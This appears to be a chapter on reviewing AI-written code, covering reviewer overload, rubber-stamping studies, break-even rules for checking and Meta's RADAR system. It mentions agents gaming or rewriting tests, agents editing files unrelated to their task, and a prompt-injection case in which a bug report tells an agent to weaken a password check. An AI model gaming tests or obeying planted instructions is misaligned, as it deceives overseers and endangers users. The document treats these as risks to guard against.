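Suppose the shop adds its second rule, 20% off orders of 500 dollars or more, and a developer has an agent write the code. The pull request changes 600 lines. Its description is clear, the tests pass, and the developer has resolved all six comments from the AI reviewer. But the agent also changed `>=` to `>` in the old condition, and no test catches the mistake. A colleague with four other pull requests waiting scrolls through the change, sees nothing odd and approves it. The change now has a person's approval, but nobody has checked what an order of exactly 100 dollars costs.

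Rubber-stamping means approving something without examining it. Developers did it long before language models, usually when they were busy or trusted the author. AI-written changes add to reviewers' workload and weaken some of the signs they once relied on to decide how closely to read.

### Why reviewers stop reading closely

The most obvious cause is volume. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By April 2026, the company's developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had about doubled. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61. To read everything as closely as before,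 a reviewer would have needed roughly

2 × (61 ÷ 35) ≈ 3.5

times as many hours.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, looked for other causes at a large software company. They don't name the company, but all four researchers worked at Microsoft during the study. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590.

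Some interviewees said authors no longer read their own code. When one reviewer asked why a change worked the way it did, the author replied that the AI had written it and they had left it unchanged. Normally a reviewer can check a change against what the author meant to do. If the author doesn't know, the reviewer has to work out the purpose from the code, which takes longer and may reproduce the AI's misunderstanding.

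Interviewees also felt pressure to approve. One said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Another mentioned a target of merging three pull requests a week. An hour spent reviewing a colleague's code doesn't help a developer meet that target.

Signs of quality have become less informative too. Reviewers used to slow down when they saw a careless description or clumsy code, but models write neatly even when they are wrong. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to help analyse blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and found developers complaining that polished code makes reviewers less careful. Others wrote that they had become suspicious of AI-written code and now read every line. These are opinions, some from companies with products to sell, but they suggest that polish is less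 likely to mislead reviewers who expect it.

Passing tests can reassure people in the same way. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written fix that did what it was meant to do but would have damaged the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed the problem only after merging the fix.

Finally, a reviewer may assume that the AI reviewer has already checked the code. In the survey, 46% of respondents said that when they relied on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. The worry is reasonable, since even Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort approved 45% of the wrong Django changes in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

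### What reviewers at Microsoft reported

Newman and colleagues sent their survey in July and August 2026 to a random sample of people who had recently commented on a pull request. Different groups answered different questions, so each comparison with the time before AI-assisted coding is based on 242 to 322 of the 2,590 responses.

| Experience while reviewing | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
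| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| I spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

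Descriptions of code changes have improved, while authors have become less able to explain their changes. This makes sense if a model writes the description, since it can describe code the author has never read. A good description is now weaker evidence that somebody understands the change.

Most reviewers (71%) also agreed that their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. More than half (56%) said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. Part of the reason is that code authors discuss design less in advance, which 44% reported and 20% denied. Someone who can have a working version in an hour may see no need to discuss the design first.

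This shift can help if the AI reviewer reliably catches small mistakes, because people can then spend their time on questions that need knowledge of the business. But human reviewers may also turn to broader questions because they don't have time to read each line. A reviewer who asked only whether the shop wanted a 20% discount and whether the code was in the right place would miss the discount fault.

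Reviewing code also left 56% of reviewers more mentally drained than before, and 53% had less patience and focus for it. Of the same group, 62% felt that conversations with authors were less of a chance to mentor them. One interviewee described being a "pass through" to the authors' language models.

Only 9% of those invited responded, and people who were struggling with reviews may have been keener to answer. The comparisons also depend on memory. The interviewees complained more than the survey respondents about some problems, such as authors ignoring comments, probably because the researchers had chosen people with unusually heavy loads.

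### Why AI review didn't go with less difficulty

Most respondents liked using AI for review, with 78% saying it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% saying it had made them faster. Four percent said quality had got worse. Yet 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, while 22% found it easier.

Newman and colleagues compared this difficulty with four measures, including whether people used AI for review and how often they did. None of the four was associated with less difficulty. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't (a correlation of 0.16).

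People with too many reviews have the most reason to start using AI, so a finding that AI users struggle more with reviews doesn't show that AI review fails. One interviewee said they had built a review agent because they could have spent eight hours a day on reviews. Suppose one developer reviews ten pull requests a week without AI, at 30 minutes each, while another reviews 30 and uses AI to cut the time from 30 minutes to 20 minutes each. The developer with AI spends ten hours a week on reviews and the other spends five. A survey would show the AI user struggling more, although the tool saves that developer five hours a week.

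The comparison group was also small, because 82% of respondents had already used AI for review and only 1% had no experience of it at all. Still, the result shows that a team can't assume its reviewers are coping just because they have an AI reviewer.

Randomly assigning the tool to reviewers could separate its effect from that of a heavy workload. In late 2024, Meta ran such a trial on a related tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a suggested code change. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), showing these suggestions to reviewers made reviews take longer because reviewers felt responsible for checking them too. Meta removed the delay by showing the suggestions only to the code's authors and collapsing them for reviewers. The models were much weaker then, but reviewers still need time to read anything a tool adds to the page.

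### What reviewers say they do

In surveys, developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. If they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 44% said they would block an AI-written change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19% for a human-written one. For AI-written code, 55% said they were most often satisfied by reasoning through the critical cases themselves, and 24% by tests. For human-written code, the figures were 29% and 41%.

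A LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders suggests that these intentions don't always lead to a full reading. LeadDev is a publisher for engineering managers, and CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026) reported the results in VentureBeat under the title *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* Of the respondents, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging. But 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit benefits if companies think their reviewers are overwhelmed, though the answers are broadly similar to those from Microsoft.

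Developers who review code carefully may also approve an agent's actions carelessly. Coding agents often ask for permission to run a command or read a file, and these actions can do damage that never appears in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more requests, but knowing about the risk didn't make people read every request.

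### What the records show

Review records aren't distorted by people misjudging or flattering themselves, but they contain only what reviewers did on the site. He et al. separated reviews with a written comment from a person from approvals without one, which they call "silent approvals". The share of pull requests with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with silent approvals stayed at about half. Some pull requests no longer received any human review. Among those that did, the share with a comment fell from about 44% to 31%, calculated from the study's figures.

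The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. So nearly all the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or the AI reviewer may already have made the comments that a person would have made. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes, which He and colleagues consider evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed. For example, a shop could overcharge customers on 100-dollar orders for months without reversing the change that caused it.

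*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared each reviewer's earlier reviews with their later ones. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents in open-source projects during the first seven months of 2025.

| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
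| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Most of the other reviews contained comments without a verdict. Just over half of the reviewers (52%) became more likely to approve, and 28% became less likely. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on particular lines in their latest reviews than in their first. The changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period.

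Yu and colleagues think that reviewers were getting used to approving. They point out that the people whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But a reviewer who finds less to object to will write fewer comments, even when reading just as carefully. The study didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, and some of the extra approvals were probably deserved because the agents were improving during those months. The longer delay doesn't show that reviewers read more carefully, since most of it may have been time in a queue.

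Other records suggest the opposite. Zhong and colleagues found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing AI-generated code than when reviewing human-written code. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests on GitHub became much less likely to be merged without human review. They also found that conclusions about independent review could reverse depending on whether the developer who started the agent counted as a reviewer or as the author.

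These studies give much better evidence that reviewers are overloaded than that they approve worse code. None of them put known faults in pull requests and counted how many the reviewers caught, as Kaufman and Murali did with assertions.

### Looking where the AI points

An AI reviewer's comments can also narrow what a person looks at. In the main experiment on this, which is now old, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024) had 29 developers review small Java and Python programs with planted problems, such as duplicated code and logic errors. Each program came with no comments, with a review by GPT-4, or with a list of all the planted problems, presented as an AI review.

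| | No comments | GPT-4 review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average problems in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Median share of planted problems found | 50% | 50% |
| Different lines of code that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 |

Reviewers kept most of GPT-4's points, so their final reviews were longer, but the extra problems they reported were mostly minor. They tended to comment on lines that GPT-4 had already marked, whereas people who started without comments looked in more varied places.

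GPT-4 alone had found 42% of the planted problems on average. If a reviewer could find 50% without help, and the two had missed problems independently, together they should have found about

1 − (0.58 × 0.50) = 71%.

The reviewers found only 50% of the problems. Some problems are hard for both people and models, so 71% was never realistic, but the reviewers seem to have added very little to what GPT-4 had given them. In one program, the hexadecimal conversion used base 8 instead of 16. GPT-4 missed this, so a reviewer who only checked GPT-4's comments would have missed it too.

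Reviewers who started from a machine-written review saved no time, even when it listed every planted problem, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They weren't more confident either.

A current AI reviewer would find far more of these problems, so following it would do less harm. But people may trust a better reviewer more and search less for what it missed. Yang and colleagues still cited the experiment in October 2026 as the controlled evidence on how AI reviews affect people. It would be worth repeating with a current model.

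### Remedies and the evidence for them

Newman and colleagues asked which measures people had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The answers are opinions, since nobody checked whether reviewers found more faults with those measures in place.

| Measure | Had used or seen it | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
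| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| Managers encourage or reward code review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The project blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| The team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

It helps if the author reads the whole change, runs the AI reviewer and deals with its comments before asking a colleague for a review. The colleague then sees fewer trivial problems, and the author is able to answer questions. One engineering manager asked everyone to do this and reran the AI review to see who had skipped it. But authors can rubber-stamp their own changes too, and an author who has misread the discount rule won't notice the fault. A useful check is to ask the author to explain, without an agent's help, why a particular line changed.

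**Smaller changes.** If the shop's developer had submitted the new rule and the rewritten condition separately, the switch from `>=` to `>` would have been one of a few changed lines instead of one of 600. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, described by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This gives some support for keeping changes simple, but the experiment varied the complexity of single revisions, not the size of whole pull requests. Splitting a change also doesn't reduce the total number of lines, and a reviewer may rush through 12 small requests as quickly as one large one.

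The author of a change can state its purpose and give evidence that it works. For the new discount, they might write: "Orders of 500 dollars or more now get 20% off. Prices below 500 must not change. I ran the old tests without editing them and added orders of 499.99 and 500." A reviewer can check each of these statements. If prices below 500 must not change, the reviewer also has a reason to ask why the old condition appears in the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that reviewers were more willing to spend time on an AI-written change if it had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, testing beyond the automatic checks and a named person responsible for it afterwards.

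Labelling a change as AI-written may not make reviewers read it more closely. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels stating the code author's seniority and whether they had used AI. The seniority label biased participants' ratings, but the AI label did not. A team that wants closer reading should ask for evidence about the change as well as a disclosure.

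Reviewers can read properly only if their employer treats reading as part of the job. When Newman and colleagues asked how people managed their own attention, setting aside more time for review and being selective about what to examine within a change tied as the most helpful strategies. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how deeply, alongside any target for output. Such targets need care, because a reviewer who must comment on half of all changes can comply by making trivial comments, such as suggesting a new name for a variable.

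Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has submitted theirs. In the discount example, the reviewer would read the rule and the change with the AI's comments collapsed, note that orders of 99, 100, 499.99 and 500 dollars need checking, work out each price, and then open the comments. This should bring the combined result closer to what two independent readers would find, but Tufano and colleagues didn't test it.

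Many developers would probably dislike working this way. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred seeing the AI's review at the start to asking for help when they wanted it, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. At Microsoft, 79% of those who answered a question about their use of AI in review used it to understand a change or guide their reading. A reasonable compromise is for reviewers to ask the AI what unfamiliar code does, but read its list of problems only after finishing their own review. Even an explanation can influence a reviewer's judgment, so this compromise also needs testing.

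### Warning signs in a team's records

The usual measures of output won't reveal rubber-stamping. At the company He and colleagues studied, merged pull requests rose and reversals stayed flat while comments became rarer. Many companies don't track much more than that. In the LeadDev survey, 24% of respondents said their organisation tracked no measures of code review, and more said theirs tracked spending on AI tokens (30%) than defects that reached production (22%).

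Several patterns deserve a closer look:

- A reviewer's silent approvals keep rising while the number of changes they comment on stays the same.
- Someone approves a 600-line change a minute after first opening it. Time since the author submitted the change is less useful, because it includes the wait.
- One person approves dozens of an agent's changes in a row. Yu and colleagues suggest having a second person inspect such streaks, and rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of one agent's changes.
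- Human comments appear only on lines where the AI reviewer has already commented.
- Authors answer questions about their code with text from an agent, or say that they don't know why a line changed.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A one-minute review may be enough if the reviewer helped write the code, and a long streak of approvals may mean the agent is doing simple work well. To find out whether reviewers are missing problems, a team can pick 20 approvals at random from those where the reviewer left no comments. Someone who knows the requirements can then read those changes closely, with enough time and without seeing the AI's comments.

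A more direct test is to plant known faults in a few pull requests, block those pull requests from merging, and count how many of the faults reviewers catch. The team should agree to this beforehand and use the results to adjust workloads, not to rank people. Some of the faults should be like the one in the discount, where the code looks tidy and the tests pass, because a quick look is most likely to miss those.

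## Deciding how much checking a change gets

If a team can't read every change closely, it is better to decide in advance what to skip than to leave the decision to whoever has the longest queue that day.

### The break-even rule

Reading a generated test always takes time, but it helps only if the test is wrong and the reader notices. Let *c* be the minutes a check takes, *p* the chance of an error, *d* the chance that the checker notices it, and *L* the minutes the error would eventually cost if it survived. Checking pays when

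*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*.

The formula in the first section helps a developer decide whether to have a model write a test. Here the test already exists, and the developer is deciding whether to read it. Under several assumptions, the smallest loss that justifies reading it is *c* ÷ (*p* × *d*).

| Assumption | Value | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes with a hidden fault | 10% | A guess that will differ between teams |
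| Tests of faulty code that enforce the fault | 15% | Close to Charoosaei and colleagues' rates for SciPy and pandas |
| Harmful tests that a reader notices | 49% | Kaufman and Murali's experiment |
| Correct tests that a reader wrongly doubts | 26% | The same experiment |
| Time to read a test | 2 minutes | Honfi and Micskei's experiments |
| Time to settle a false doubt | 3 minutes | A guess |

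With these values, 10% × 15% = 1.5% of generated tests are harmful. Ignoring false doubts for the moment, reading a test pays if a harmful one would cost more than

2 ÷ (0.015 × 0.49) ≈ 272 minutes,

or about 4.5 hours. False doubts add an average of about 0.77 minutes per test, which raises the threshold to 6.3 hours. The next table shows how other changes affect it.

| Situation | Minutes per test | Harmful tests noticed per 1,000 read | Break-even loss |
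| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading time only | 2.0 | 7.4 | 4.5 hours |
| With false doubts | 2.8 | 7.4 | 6.3 hours |
| The reader notices 90% of harmful tests | 2.8 | 13.5 | 3.4 hours |
| Only 5% of changes have a hidden fault | 2.8 | 3.7 | 12.6 hours |
| A second person reads the test after the first | 2.8 | 3.7 | 12.3 hours |

The last three rows include false doubts, and each changes one thing from the row with 6.3 hours.

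The loss of about six hours from one bad test includes the time spent dealing with the fault that the test enforces. A developer who notices that a test expects 100 dollars instead of 90 will usually find the overcharge too. If refunding and apologizing to each overcharged customer takes ten minutes, the loss passes 6.3 hours after 38 orders. A wrong test for a script that the shop will delete next week would rarely waste that much time.

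A quicker check also lowers the threshold. If a comment above each assertion quotes the discount rule, and the developer needs only 30 seconds to compare the two, the threshold falls from 6.3 hours to about 2.9 hours.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same rule for people who check data that a model has extracted from financial documents. Its version uses the error rate after review instead of the chance that a reviewer notices an error, so it also covers reviewers who introduce mistakes. A review that leaves as many errors as before isn't worth doing, even if it is free.

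In Xiang and colleagues' contest experiment, GPT-5.5 broke more of Claude Opus 4.7's solutions than it fixed, so its review would not have been worthwhile even if it were free. In the pairings where review helped, each additional correct solution cost about $1.40 when Opus reviewed GPT-5.5's work and $0.95 when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own. Opus alone still solved more problems than either pairing, so paying for a better model to write the code was better value than paying for a reviewer.

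Most of the cost of AI review is the time people spend on its findings. In Shen and colleagues' experiment with Django changes, a review cost on average about nine cents with Claude Opus 5.5, three cents with Sonnet and half a cent with Haiku. If a developer costs 100 dollars an hour, nine cents pays for about three seconds of their time. By the earlier estimate, Opus would reject about nine wrong changes and seven correct ones out of 100. If a developer spent ten minutes on each rejection, they would spend about 18 minutes for each wrong change caught. That figure is low partly because 17% of those changes were wrong.

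### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats checks as independent, but people often miss the same errors. The 12.3 hours for a second reader is based on that reader noticing 49% of the harmful tests the first one missed. If both learned the discount rule from the same badly written ticket, the second will probably notice far fewer. A second reader is more useful if they learned the requirement from another source.

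People also learn how the code works by reading changes to it, and the rule doesn't account for this. Skipping one change loses very little knowledge, but if everybody skips changes to the pricing code for a year, there may be nobody who can repair it quickly when it fails.

Rare disasters are hard to include in an estimate of the average loss because a team's records may not contain any. Suppose one harmful test in 1,000 leads to a failure that wastes 10,000 hours. This adds ten hours to the average loss per harmful test, enough to justify reading every test in the example. But a team that has dealt with 200 harmful tests has an 82% chance of having seen no such failure, in which case its records would make the average loss look much smaller than it is.

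Waiting has a cost too, and a day in a queue may cost more than the two-minute check that follows it. If a team has more worthwhile checks than hours to do them, it can rank them by *p* × *d* × *L* ÷ *c*, the expected saving per minute, and start at the top. Two minutes spent checking the price of a 100-dollar order would probably rank above an hour spent checking the layout of an internal sales report.

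### Research on the cost of verification

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. Their "verification surplus" is close to the break-even rule:

(chance the AI is wrong) × (chance of noticing) × (value of redoing the task) − (cost of checking).

The value of redoing the task accounts for the time it takes and the chance that the worker also gets it wrong. The worker notices more errors by looking harder, but finds fewer additional errors with each increase in effort, and so has to choose how hard to look.

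In the model, a small difference in checking ability can change the best way to work. The gain from delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so a worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing. Similarly, in the test example, if a harmful test wastes five hours, a developer who notices 90% of harmful tests should read each test, but one who notices 49% should not.

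In the model, a developer can also have less reason to check a test than the company does. Suppose a harmful test would take up one hour of the developer's time and ten hours of the company's. Skipping the check then makes sense for the developer but not for the company. Because the workers in the model are fully rational, careless approval could happen even among people who don't overtrust AI. The model doesn't measure how often this happens, but it suggests that a company should make time for checking and reward it.

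*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies a similar idea to the whole economy. It argues that the cost of automating work keeps falling as computing improves, but human time restricts how far the cost of verifying that work can fall. People first adopted AI widely for things they could check in seconds, such as images and short pieces of code. As agents take on longer tasks, companies have a growing incentive to use unverified work, because other people bear part of the harm it causes.

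Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can do the checking. Experts learn by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs reduces the number of future experts. They warn against having AI verify AI because the two may share blind spots. These arguments are theoretical and may underestimate how much tools can reduce the checking people have to do. For example, Meta's catching tests can let an engineer answer one question about a change instead of reading all of it.

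Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much AI output a person would have to check in six kinds of financial document work, such as extracting a fund's terms. The aim was to leave errors in no more than 1% of the results. When the models only did the task, a person had to check everything. When the models also cited a source and stated their confidence in each result, the share a person had to check fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the 1% limit in 17 of 20 combinations of task and model.

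The models were 94.8% accurate with citations and confidence ratings and 96.2% accurate without them. The saving came from letting the reader skip the results with the highest confidence ratings. Having the models check their own work reduced the share to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long as the basic version and stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 cases.

Most of Ahuja's documents were artificial, and none of the tasks involved code. The confidence ratings were only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A team should check a sample of the generated tests that a model is confident about before letting developers skip reviewing such tests.

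### How Meta decides which changes to skip

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a large system that sorts changes by risk. In one year, the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. The typical change that people merged also had 106% more significant lines. Together, these figures suggest each developer produced about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

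Meta's answer was RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. It merges some changes without waiting for a person and sends the rest to human reviewers. A typical change goes through four steps:

1. **Eligibility.** RADAR checks who or what wrote the change and which code it affects. It excludes open-source code, code covered by financial reporting law and anything that requires additional reviews. Human authors must have a suitable role or enough recent experience, and belong to a team rota for handling failures.
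2. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, a failure in the live product. By default, a human-written change must be among the safest 5% to continue. The limit is 20% for most AI-written changes and 50% for trusted automation.
3. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each part into safe and risky categories. Safe ones include formatting, deleting unused code and adding tests. Risky ones include logic errors, security weaknesses and large structural changes. The model must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher, and a single risk signal sends the change to a person.
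4. **Merging.** Automated changes wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them. Human authors can merge straight away and get a review afterwards. If the change passes stricter checks, it needs no human review at all.

When a program applies a fixed rule, such as replacing an old function name everywhere, Meta can approve the rule once instead of reviewing every edit. This is a good use of people's time because one check covers thousands of edits.

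RADAR also checks the history of each automated task. Many AI-written changes at Meta come from "runbooks", stored instructions for jobs such as simplifying complicated functions. A runbook qualifies only if it has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reversed its changes. Each runbook has a daily limit, which restricts how far a new fault can spread before someone notices. This track record may be why the risk limit is looser for trusted automation than for human authors.

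### What RADAR's results show

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the study. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common.

These comparisons don't show that automatic review is safer than human review, because RADAR selects low-risk changes. It might approve a correction to a comment in the shop's discount code, but if someone changed `>=` to `>`, it should send the change to a person. The comment correction is less likely to cause an incident no matter who reviews it.

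The risk score alone could produce a large difference in incident rates, even if the AI reviewer had no effect. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The incident rate among the remaining 90% would then be less than a thirteenth of the rate among the flagged changes. RADAR is usually much more selective than this, and its other rules remove more of the risk.

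Meta's way of counting may also make RADAR look better than it is. The rates are per change reviewed, including more than 200,000 changes that RADAR didn't merge. If all the incidents and reversals came from merged changes, the rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high. RADAR would still look good, with about a thirtieth of the incident rate and just over half the reversal rate of the changes it was compared with.

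Some more direct evidence supports RADAR. Experts at Meta examined every incident that followed a RADAR review and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. But the experts already knew what had gone wrong, which makes it hard to judge what a reviewer would have noticed beforehand.

A better test would be to take changes that RADAR would approve, send a random half to human reviewers, and compare the results. Incidents are rare among these changes, so the test would need a very large sample. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, which should make that possible at Meta.

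RADAR may be worthwhile even if it is no safer than a person. Suppose an ordinary change has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an incident, and a ten-minute review would catch half of those incidents. Reviewing the change saves time overall if an incident takes up more than about 330 hours of work. For a change with a fiftieth of the risk, an incident would have to take up more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. These numbers are invented and leave out smaller faults, but they show why a company might start by skipping review for the safest changes.

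Adams and colleagues also loosened the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Afterwards, RADAR approved about 60% of eligible changes. They conclude that loosening the limit didn't reduce safety, but they report incident and reversal rates for the whole rollout, not separately for the periods before and after they loosened it. A small increase in risk might not show up in the combined rates.

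RADAR is faster. The median time to close a change reportedly fell by "over 330%", which can't be literal, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reads it as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. Simple changes would probably close sooner anyway, so RADAR may not have caused all of this reduction. The median time changes spent in review was 35% lower.

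One weakness of RADAR is that a new test can be merged without anyone having to check its expected result. The AI reviewer counts added tests as a sign of safety. RADAR sensibly excludes any runbook with "test" in its name so that automation can't alter tests without human oversight, but a runbook with another name, or a human author, could still add a test to an otherwise safe change.

A new test doesn't change what customers pay, so it is unlikely to cause an incident straight away. But the test may be fault-enforcing, and Meta's incident and reversal rates would probably not reveal this. A team that copies RADAR should have a person check new expected results, even when the rest of the change can go through automatically.

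Automatic approval also means fewer people learn about each change. Adams and colleagues think accepting this loss is currently worthwhile because the changes RADAR handles differ from those that people usually review, but they expect this to change if RADAR covers more of the code. Houck likewise warns companies not to treat finding defects as the only purpose of review.

### Teams that build without human review

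RADAR leaves riskier changes to people, but some teams have gone further. StrongDM, a security software company, set up a small AI team in July 2025 and barred people from both writing and reviewing its code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) explains the reasoning. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, had noticed that models from late 2024 onwards could work on a program for a long time without their errors piling up.

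The team found that ordinary tests weren't enough, because agents gamed or rewrote them. So they wrote "scenarios", descriptions of what a user should be able to do, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model judged what share of the attempts at these scenarios would probably satisfy the user. The team built working copies of services such as Slack and Google Drive so that they could run thousands of scenarios an hour.

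This is a serious attempt at independent checking, and it deals with some of the cheating described earlier. But a scenario can contain the same misunderstanding as the code, and a copy of Slack can differ from the real service just as a mock can. The judge is also a language model and may overlook the same problems as the coding agent.

StrongDM's approach isn't cheap either. McCarthy suggests that a team should spend at least 1,000 dollars a day on AI for each engineer. An eight-hour day of human work at 100 dollars an hour costs 800 dollars. The AI spending pays for writing code as well as checking it, but checking still costs money after a team ends human review.

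A team at OpenAI made human review optional while using Codex to build an internal product with about a million lines of code in five months (Lopopolo, 2026, *Harness engineering*). The team started with three engineers and grew to seven. Agents reviewed each other's work and could merge it themselves. Lopopolo argues that when agents work much faster than people can read, waiting for human review delays the work more than fixing mistakes later.

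That argument makes sense for this product. Its users were OpenAI staff and a few outside testers, and the team could fix a mistake quickly, so *L* was probably small. Lopopolo says the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produces code slowly, and warns against assuming the results apply to projects without similar tools. The team also doesn't know whether the code will remain well organised over several years.

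Skipping review didn't save the OpenAI team all the time that review would have taken. At first, the team spent every Friday, 20% of its week, cleaning up poor AI-written code. Monperrus, who argues for ending most human review, cites a figure of 10% to 15% of working hours for review at large organisations. The comparison is rough because the OpenAI team was producing far more code than usual. The team later wrote its standards down as rules, and agents now do much of the cleanup.

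Monperrus argues that human review should not generally be mandatory. He argues that it takes time and delays releases, and that each human review prevents fewer defects as AI reviewers find a growing share of them. He also thinks people tend to rubber-stamp AI-written code, which gives a company false assurance. He would still require a person to approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible.

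In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 found most of the bugs that people had missed. But it also missed about one in five of the bugs that people had caught, so human review was still useful. If people are rubber-stamping changes, a company can give them fewer changes to read instead of ending review.

### Guidance that requires human review

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice, recommends in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that a developer review, understand and approve all AI-generated code before anyone merges it. An AI reviewer's approval doesn't count. Each change should also have a human owner who is responsible for it afterwards.

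Agents often edit files that have nothing to do with the task, and a reviewer who concentrates on the requested change may overlook those edits. OWASP does not treat a passing test suite as independent assurance if the same agent wrote the code and the tests.

Attackers can also give instructions to an agent. An agent asked to fix a bug may read a public bug report that contains hidden instructions to weaken a password check. The break-even rule handles this badly because an attacker chooses where to put a flaw. If a team announces that it never reads changes to documentation, an attacker has a reason to hide something there. A team that skips reviewing some kinds of change should still read a random sample of them.

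Defra, the UK government department for the environment and food, has similar guidance. It calls human review of AI-generated code essential and requires a second reviewer for security-critical code. It also wants a person to approve anything an AI system does to a database or merges into a codebase.

The volunteers who develop Debian, a widely used operating system, voted on AI-generated contributions in August 2026. The winning option in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Debian expects contributors to understand, review and test AI output before submitting it, and holds them responsible for the result. It encourages them to disclose that they used AI but doesn't require it.

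Newman and colleagues list Debian's resolution among the guidelines that require human review of every pull request, but it only calls for review by the person who submits the work. An author who has misread a requirement could follow the resolution and still miss the mistake.

Debian voters rejected a proposal to ban AI-generated contributions, with 257 preferring "none of the above" to the ban and 144 preferring the ban. Supporters of the ban argued that a newcomer who submits AI output adds to the reviewers' work without learning how Debian's software fits together, and so can't replace a reviewer who burns out. Catalini and colleagues make much the same argument about junior jobs.

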